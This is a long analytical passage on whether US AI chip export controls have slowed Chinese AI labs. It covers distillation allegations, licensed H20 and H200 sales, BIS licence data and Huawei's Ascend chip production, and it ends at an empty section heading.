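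Chinese labs also store their models' parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the same model fits on far fewer chips. Alibaba has worked hard on 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run at that precision. Reducing precision too far makes a model's answers worse. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, says Chinese developers have accepted some loss of accuracy in return for speed and lower cost.

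*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, says chip scarcity under the controls probably encouraged many of these advances. Chan also thinks Chinese labs care more about efficiency largely out of necessity. But efficiency alone is a weak explanation for a narrower gap. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs, which have many more chips, can get the same gains from each chip. American labs and chipmakers are working on low-precision formats too. Efficiency gains help China catch up only to the extent that its labs find them first or use them more fully.

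### Following and sharing

The first lab to develop a method also has to run the experiments that fail. If one idea in ten works, a follower who knows which one can skip the other nine. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, DeepSeek could concentrate its chips on it with much more confidence.

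Chinese labs also save each other work. DeepSeek published its training method for R1, and Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. When several labs can use one lab's results, the country can do more with a limited stock of chips. Chan sees these papers as evidence of real innovation and says American researchers do too.

Following the leader helps a lab get close but not get ahead. It should produce a lag of some months that never quite disappears, and Epoch AI found such a lag throughout the period since 2023. Some of China's progress therefore rests on experiments that American labs ran on American chips, and a ban on selling chips can't stop Chinese labs from using the results.

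### Distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's answers is common and often uncontroversial. American labs do it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of doing this on an industrial scale. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, and American companies now share information to prevent them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compete with the labs they accuse.

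The allegations were a main subject of "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", a hearing held on 16 April by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published the same day, listed distillation alongside smuggling and lawful purchases of chips and tools. The chairman, John Moolenaar, said Chinese companies rely on Western models to develop their own. According to *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, an account by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for trade protection, the witnesses were more interested in other, more obvious problems.

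Chan, one of the three witnesses, called the campaigns serious but said they did not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, finding in a joint report of 20 November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. IFP also calls distillation a key reason for the small lag. The Chinese government has rejected the American charge that Chinese developers distil aggressively and maliciously, ServerNews reports.

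If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted across the three labs averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to give a model its general knowledge, but the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, need much less material. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, one-twentieth of the number of exchanges Anthropic counted. Distillation could therefore help a great deal with particular skills, provided that the lab already had a strong model to train.

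Distillation also replaces some of a lab's own compute. To produce long worked solutions itself, a lab would need a capable model and the chips to run it many times. If it trains on a rival's answers instead, the rival's chips have already done that work. So if distillation explains much of the narrow gap, the gap doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese labs would be benefiting from American compute.

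### Chips bought before the limits closed

The controls tightened gradually, and Chinese companies bought many powerful chips in the meantime. ChinaTalk estimates that they acquired about 198,000 A100s before October 2022. Over the following year they legally bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, the versions Nvidia made for China. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

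Together, these chips amount to about 217,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of ChinaTalk's total. That is still a lot compared with what a single training run requires. V3 needed 2,048 H800s, so China's stock of that chip could have supported more than 50 such runs at once. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

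DeepSeek trained its famous model on chips it could buy legally until October 2023, so its success in early 2025 is poor evidence of what Chinese labs could do under strict controls. As the largest training runs grow, the older chips provide a smaller share of the computing power needed, and labs have to get the rest from newer sources.

### Signs of scarcity

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. IFP quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Understanding AI article, based on a ten-day trip to several of China's most prominent AI companies in 2026, concluded that compute shortages are holding them back. Developers have some interest in saying so, since a shortage makes their results look more impressive and is an argument for letting them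 buy more chips.

Moonshot's experience in July is harder to dismiss as public relations. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked compute, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, in which the Mexican university UDLAP's Observatorio Global summarizes a South China Morning Post article. The release was probably Moonshot's best chance yet to win customers. *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by the market research firm Creative Strategies, says the company had neared its server limit and paused sign-ups while it added capacity.

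The pause shows that a lab can rank near the top and still have too few chips to sell what it has made. It doesn't prove that export controls were to blame, because a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm a company in any country. DeepSeek users reported similar trouble in November. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, a Straits Times column (Lim, 2026), describes daily limits for free users, a cap on message length, and long conversations that the service cut off.

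Chinese companies have, however, found enough compute for use of their models to grow more than a thousandfold in two years. BOFIT cites the head of China's National Data Administration, who said that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, compared with around 100 billion at the start of 2024. More efficient models account for some of that growth, but chips were short only relative to demand that grew even faster.

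### What would have happened without the controls

Saying that the controls failed requires comparing today's gap with the gap that would exist without them, which nobody can observe. A seven-month lag would mean the controls had achieved nothing if the lag would have been the same without them. The controls would have preserved the whole American lead if Chinese labs would otherwise have drawn level, and they would have backfired if the lag would otherwise have been a year.

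Graylin's observation that the gap shrank while Washington added restrictions doesn't show which of these is right. Chinese labs also gained experienced researchers, money and a large home market in those years, and any of those gains could have narrowed the gap even if the controls slowed the labs down.

Chinese companies also spend much less on AI than American ones. Chan points out that Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned $650 billion for 2026. BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres last year as Chinese companies did. At these spending levels, China would probably have far less compute than the United States even if it could buy any chip it wanted.

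But companies also spend less when they can't buy what they need. IFP reported that when the H20 was available, three Chinese companies placed orders worth over $16 billion, almost as much as Alibaba planned to invest in a whole year. This suggests that Chinese buyers would have spent considerably more in an open market. It is uncertain how much more they would have spent, and whether Nvidia could have supplied them without selling less to Americans.

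In Rhodium's scenarios, the American lead in compute would double in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1, if Washington strictly enforced its controls on rented and smuggled chips and withdrew licences for the H200. These forecasts concern chips, not the quality of models. They imply that China has benefited from loose enforcement, so the record so far can't show what strict enforcement would do.

### Telling a hidden effect from none

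If the controls have no effect on models, the lag should stay about the same or keep shrinking as training runs get larger and the older Nvidia chips become less useful. If the effect is delayed, the lag should grow, first in the abilities that take the most compute to develop. The lag has grown since late October, which fits a delayed effect, but this change is recent and covers few releases.

Comparing companies within China could also help show whether chips matter. Chan says the shortage is worst for start-ups. If chips matter, companies with large data centres abroad should gradually pull ahead of equally talented start-ups at home. That hasn't clearly happened. ByteDance had the top Chinese model on Arena in March, but Moonshot, a start-up, had the best-known Chinese model in July.

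The most helpful information would be how many experiments the labs run, how much compute goes into each model and what share of their chips is tied up serving users. These figures would all reveal a shortage that rankings don't show. ChinaTalk proposes requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which would at least show how much compute Chinese labs rent. It argues that without a credible total, judgments about the controls are based on hunches.

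Those who think the controls failed reasonably reply that supporters could excuse any result by saying the harm to Chinese AI is hidden or still to come, and that they have had four years to show some. They argue that the burden of proof should fall on supporters because the drawbacks are already visible. Nvidia has lost sales, and China has put a national effort into making its own chips. Chan, who supports keeping the controls, thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the country's chip development in the longer run. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP report from late November, made much the same point about the latest restrictions. For those who think the controls failed, a lead of a few months was never worth these drawbacks, even if the controls did preserve it.

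Supporters of the controls could answer that a lead of a few months may soon matter more. Rhodium associates Anthropic and others who favour strict controls with the argument that AI systems will increasingly build their own successors, and that whoever has the most compute at that point could gain a decisive lead. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others expect more ordinary development, in which tighter controls would mainly push China towards self-reliance.

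Supporters should also say what would prove them wrong. By the formula above, doubling the American lead in compute should eventually put Chinese models about six months further behind, if nothing else changes. If Washington enforces the controls strictly, the American lead in compute reaches 12 to 1, and Chinese models are still only seven months behind a year or two later, it will be hard to argue that the controls' effect is merely delayed.

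## Licensed sales: the H20 cutoff and the H200 reopening

Chinese companies can legally buy American AI chips when BIS grants the seller a licence. The Trump administration cut off this supply in April 2025 by stopping sales of Nvidia's H20. It let H20 sales resume in July and allowed sales of the much faster H200 in December, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying either. BIS had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips by May 2026, but few seem to have reached China.

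### Designing a chip to fit the limits

American rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Chips generally handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the result is about the same for both. Nvidia gives 16-bit speeds of 148 trillion operations per second for the H20 and 989 trillion for the H200:

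H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The October 2023 limits cover every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 has more than three times that. A second limit covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 that pack their performance into a small area. The H20 is dense enough to fall under it, but its TPP is 32 points too low. A third limit covers even denser chips, with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 TPP points per square millimetre. The H20's density is about 2.9.

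The 2022 limits also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia only had to slow those links for the A800 and H800. BIS dropped that test in 2023, so for the H20 Nvidia had to slow the processor instead. It kept the memory fast because the rules set no limit on memory speed. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100 and 4,800 for the H200.

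This makes the H20 poor for training and good for answering users. DeepSeek's V3 run on 2,048 H800s would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s to finish in the same time. But to write an answer, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory for every token. If those parameters take up 30 gigabytes, an H20 can write at most 133 tokens per second for a single user and an H200 at most 160. The H20 falls further behind when serving many users at once, because each read of the parameters then serves all of them, and calculation speed becomes the limit.

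### The cutoff of April 2025

Nvidia earned $12–15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary that argues the United States has lost the Chinese chip market for good. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the published performance limits had not changed.

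In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) booked a charge of $4.5 billion, $1 billion less than it had first announced, for chips in stock and supplies it had promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the cutoff and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, for which it forecast revenue of $45 billion. That puts lost sales over the two quarters at about $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to this total would count some chips twice, at cost and at selling price.

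Nvidia has grown very quickly without these sales, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier. Losing the Chinese market has cost it a great deal of money, but there is little sign that this has left the company short of research funds.

### Two reversals in Washington and a refusal in Beijing

In July 2025, the Commerce Department said it would license the H20 after all. The next month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. President Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete. Lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

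By then, Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. The country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and the authorities advised companies not to buy it. Nvidia sold few H20s after the reversal. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the weeks before the cutoff. Brookings overstates this slightly in writing that Nvidia sold none, and adds that the company stopped making the chip.

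On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. This time the government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they incur the tariff when they enter the United States for an inspection that the licences require before they go on to China. In its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

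### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into force with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The speeds below are the manufacturers' own figures.

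| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| Limit for case-by-case review | – | under 21,000 | under 6,500 |

The MI325X is within half a per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is well over both limits. But the new TPP limit is nearly nine times the score of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier.

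To qualify for case-by-case review, the seller has to meet several conditions:

- **American supply:** The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- **Volume:** Total exports of a model to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since that model's launch.
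- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check every shipment's specifications in the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.
- **Users:** The chips must not go to military or weapons users. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the seller has to list those who will use the chips remotely from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Trained models:** A cloud company that rents out the chips may not pass on the parameters of models trained on them to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

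Read literally, the last condition would stop a Chinese lab from training a model on rented H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Moonshot usually do with their models. BIS says it will routinely check sellers' statements, but most of the facts about users and security must come from the Chinese buyer.

The volume condition is looser than it looks because it counts all American shipments since the model's launch, including the large numbers of H200s that American customers bought before they moved on to Blackwell.

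The presumption of denial remains for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish data on Nvidia's and AMD's. The companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number as 879,868. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000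 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

BIS thus approved about 26% of the chips requested. Some applications for the rest may still have been pending.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
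| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Kuaishou (video app) | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride hailing) | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the approved chips. The number 75,000 appears so often that it looks like a cap on each chipmaker's sales to one buyer. A cluster of 75,000 H200s would still be about 37 times as large as the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

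The committee complained mainly that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. The department added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, Inquisitr notes. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales.

An approval only allows a sale. EconoTimes reports that the BIS tables date from 11 May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped". They do not cover later deliveries.

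### Whether sales were really zero

Brookings said in June that Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May, which fits the BIS tables. It also said that American chip companies have "exactly zero market share" in China, which was slightly too strong even then. AMD had reported about $390 million in sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 from the MI308, a chip in the H20's class.

Nvidia began selling H200s to China soon afterwards. In its August report, Nvidia said that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments" and that they brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter, or less than $890 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 30,000 H200s, about 1% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Nvidia had already written off $400 million on H200s because demand had weakened. EconoTimes cites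 a report that Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China altogether.

Nvidia's forecasts, which people also cite as evidence of zero sales, are weak evidence about deliveries. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its February 2026 forecast, and it has repeated that assumption every quarter since. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, shows it again in November. In May, Nvidia made the same assumption for a quarter in which it later shipped some H200s.

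However, Nvidia's August report also showed $7.9 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong in the quarter to July, almost double the figure a year earlier. Gaming and workstation chips cannot account for all of this, because Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres were only $7.2 billion. The likely explanation is that Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. A Chinese manufacturer may buy processors, build them into servers and ship them to another country. The $7.9 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

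### The argument for selling

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This reasoning is the reverse of Dossier's. Supporters expect that while Chinese companies can buy a good Nvidia chip, most will put off moving their software to Huawei's, so Huawei will get fewer orders and have fewer engineers finding faults in its platform. They expect American labs to stay ahead because their chips are better than those Nvidia sells to China.

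Licensed sales weaken Huawei only if American chips replace Chinese ones. When computing power is scarce, a Chinese company may buy every Nvidia and Huawei chip it can get. Huawei then loses no orders, and China has more computing power. Supporters can reply that software matters more than orders, since engineers with a choice would still do their best work on Nvidia's platform.

Dependence is also useful to Washington mainly because Washington could cut off the supply, and a buyer who expects that has good reason not to become dependent. According to Brookings, this is one of the main reasons Beijing turned down the H200. Washington had allowed the H20, blocked it and allowed it again within a few months, and Chinese officials expected the same to happen to any American chip that Chinese labs used successfully.

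Brookings also thinks Beijing is willing to accept weaker AI models for some years in return for a strong chip industry. It compares the policy with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s, China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while the Chinese network UnionPay was still developing. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not get a licence until 2020 and Visa is still waiting for one. By the time Mastercard processed its first domestic payment, in 2024, UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals. The comparison helps explain Beijing's patience, but it is a weaker guide to whether the chip policy will succeed, because a payment network is much easier to copy than a leading chip factory.

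### The argument against selling

Opponents say that Chinese labs lack computing power more than anything else, so the United States should not supply it. If the chips approved in the licence data were all H200s and MI325Xs, they would amount to roughly a million H100-equivalents. That is more than a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to China and over a fifth of IFP's higher estimate. The 3.4 million chips requested would have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total.

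The H200 would also help with training, the task the H20 is least suited to. Selling H200s to China could leave fewer chips for American customers. Nvidia said in August that it was short of some supplies, and a factory that makes H200s for China has less capacity for other chips. BIS tries to prevent this through its supply conditions, but it relies on the sellers' own figures for orders and production.

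It is less clear how long the benefit would last. The Council on Foreign Relations argues against relaxing the rules because leading training runs are growing 4.2-fold a year. Supporters of sales can use the same figure to argue that one large sale of older chips would do limited harm, because the chips would soon lose much of their value for training.

### What the refusal says about both arguments

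Neither side's prediction has been properly tested, because Beijing stopped the sales before many chips arrived. Both Nvidia and Brookings attribute the lack of sales mainly to the Chinese government. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips.

The strategy of selling American chips to keep China dependent on them has failed so far because Beijing has kept the chips out. But Beijing's resistance suggests that sales could maintain dependence, since Chinese officials would have had less reason to block the chips if they thought they posed no threat to Huawei. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who writes that large purchases of H200s could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and give companies less reason to adapt their software to them.

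The timing suggests that the H20 cutoff hurt supporters of sales. Until April 2025, Beijing let companies spend billions of dollars on the chip, but by August it was warning them against buying it. The cutoff was probably not the only reason for the change, since China had been trying to build its own chips for years and Huawei's were improving. Lutnick's remark probably contributed too.

The licence data also cast doubt on Dossier's claim that Chinese customers would not return if Washington lifted the controls. A year after the H20 cutoff, Nvidia and AMD were asking to sell them 3.4 million chips. Both had reason to ask for plenty, but they would hardly have asked for so many without interested buyers. Brookings argues that Chinese companies don't need American chips, but it also says they would be "delighted" to have more and would rather not depend on Huawei, which competes with Alibaba,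 ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing. Chinese companies seem willing to come back, but their government is preventing them.

The harm opponents feared has not happened either. Licensed H200s had added at most about 1% to China's compute by July 2026, so they can't explain how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the American frontier that month. But if BIS leaves the approvals in place, Beijing could let the chips in while Huawei is short of capacity and block them again once Huawei catches up. China would then have the extra compute without staying dependent on American chips, which is the worst result for both American camps.

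The refusal also makes it harder to judge the export controls by China's results in 2026. Washington has continued to block Blackwell and later generations, but Beijing has caused part of China's chip shortage since the first licences. The American rules therefore only partly explain why a Chinese lab runs out of computing power, as Moonshot did in July.

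## Huawei's Ascend chips and China's domestic supply

Critics of the April 2025 H20 cutoff say it sped up the growth of a Chinese rival to Nvidia. In August 2025, Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* warned that cutting China off from American-designed chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025) makes a similar case against the controls as a whole. If they are right, Chinese companies should have ordered more domestic chips after the cutoff, and Huawei should have made more and better chips.

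Orders have clearly risen, and Huawei makes many more Ascend chips, but it built its 2025 chips largely from foreign parts obtained before the cutoff. Its newest processor is slower than the one it was already making in spring 2025, by the measure used in US export rules.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | 66% | about 40% | about 8% |
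| Huawei's share | – | about 40% | about 50% |
| Huawei's AI chip revenue | – | $7.5bn | $12bn |
| Ascend chips made | – | 800,000 | 1.5m |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | – | about 570,000 | 880,000 |

The 2024 share comes from Dossier. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports the later shares, which are estimates by the brokerage Bernstein. Epoch AI estimated the production. The cutoff fell in mid-2025, so that year's figures cover months both before and after it.

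### Orders

Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, expected after China's March 2025 legislative session that Nvidia would keep dominating the Chinese market for the foreseeable future, but in June 2026 she told the Associated Press that it had "definitely lost significant ground to Huawei". Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei concedes that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

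Nvidia was also losing market share before the cutoff. Jensen Huang says the company had about 95% of the market before the controls, and Dossier's figure for 2024 is nearly 30 points lower. In Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's share falls by 32 points between 2025 and 2026, but Huawei's rises by only 10. Much of the rest probably goes to other Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also expected Cambricon to gain share.

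Prices are better evidence of strong demand than market shares, because Nvidia's share would fall even if nobody bought an extra Ascend. Jordamøn reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in spring 2026 pushed Ascend prices up by about 20%. Huawei later raised the price of one new model, the 950DT, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

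But the price rises also suggest that Huawei is selling everything it can make. If so, it would probably have sold nearly as many chips, at lower prices, had the H20 stayed on the market. The extra income can pay for expansion, but that will take time to yield more chips. Huawei's forecast revenue for 2026 is no higher than what Nvidia earned from the H20 alone in 2024.

### How many chips Huawei makes

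Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a higher forecast from Mizuho Securities. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI, is 800,000. Epoch's notes on memory use imply that Huawei made about 110,000 more in the last months of 2024, which is the only indication of its production rate before the cutoff.

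Counting chips overstates the growth in computing power because the newer chips are less powerful. The number of chips rises by 88% from 2025 to 2026. The leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has about 0.8 times the processing power of an H100, and the new 950 series has about 0.5 times. At those ratios, the 2025 output equals roughly 570,000 H100s, and total computing power rises by about 55% in 2026.

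Huawei obtained many of the parts for its 2025 chips well before the H20 cutoff. CFR reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's computing circuits, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought them through a shell company, Sophgo. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million chips if none failed in assembly.

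Much of the memory came from abroad as well. A teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies with memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, shortly before the American memory controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. The firms were stockpiling in response to those controls, not to the loss of the H20.

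### Why Huawei can't make more

SMIC, which now makes most of Huawei's dies, prints its most advanced chips with older lithography machines because the controls keep it from buying newer ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, its next generation of chips.

Many of SMIC's dies also fail. The share that works, known as the yield, falls steeply with the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield is

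e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies of 137 mm² work. At the same rate of defects, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would.

The formula helps explain why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 mm² in the 910C, which has two, to about 400 mm² in the 950. With the defect rate from Epoch AI's example, yields would rise from 18% to 35%. A wafer would then give more than three times as many working dies and about twice as much computing power, even though each die is slower. The example's 70% is an assumption, and Mizuho estimated the 910C's actual yield at around 30% in May 2025.

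Dies are no longer the main limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline, Ascend production needs at most 20,000.

The scarcer part is high-bandwidth memory. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to produce it in quantity by the start of 2026. Epoch AI therefore worked out Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each chip:

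| Chip | Made in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

By these estimates, chips with foreign memory provide about 44% of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative, but it is more confident that the stockpile will run out this year. Huawei says it designed the memory for both 950 models itself and describes the memory in the 950PR as a low-cost kind of high-bandwidth memory. In a purported photograph of the chip, however, the memory appears to sit too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory.

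SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. But Epoch AI calculates that Chinese high-bandwidth memory would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents of Ascend chips in 2028. That is not much more than Huawei's total for 2026, partly because some of the new supply just replaces the stockpile.

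### Better chips, or only more of them

The table compares the chips by total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. Rubin's TPP comes from Epoch AI's estimate that it will be 17.5 times as fast as the 950.

| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 36,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,800 | 3.2 |
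| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 140,000 | 22.0 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027, planned | 16,000 | at least 8.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028, planned | 32,000 | 14.4 |

Before the cutoff, Chinese chips were catching up. Blablová and Rahman found that the Western lead in processing speed had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, the gap between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200. The lead has grown since then. Nvidia's B300 has about four times the total processing performance (TPP) of the 910C and nearly seven times that of the 950. The 970 will be the first Ascend chip to come near the B200, four years after the B200's release.

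Some descriptions of the 950 are more flattering. Industry analysts told the Associated Press that it was roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 but says it trails the H200 in both compute and memory bandwidth. The descriptions are probably confusing because the 950 can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 can't. A 950 does 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, almost exactly what an H200 does at 8 bits, but the 950 is half as fast at 8 bits.

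The 950 does improve on the 910C in ways that TPP does not measure. Unlike the 910C, it natively supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which save a lot of computation when a model is answering users. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) also lists the 950's bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips as two and a half times the 910C's. The H20 cutoff is unlikely to have caused these improvements, because Xu announced the 950's detailed specifications in September 2025, only five months after the cutoff, and engineers usually need years to design a processor.

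The Ascend 960 could be the first sign of faster progress. Xu originally promised it for the last quarter of 2027. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei split the chip into two versions in September 2026 and moved the training version forward by three quarters. If that version arrives in early 2027 at the promised speed, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's chip instead of 17.5 times. Huawei plans to double the speed with each generation, but smaller transistors can provide little of that gain. It will have to use larger dies or more dies per chip, which risks more manufacturing failures.

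### Linking many chips together

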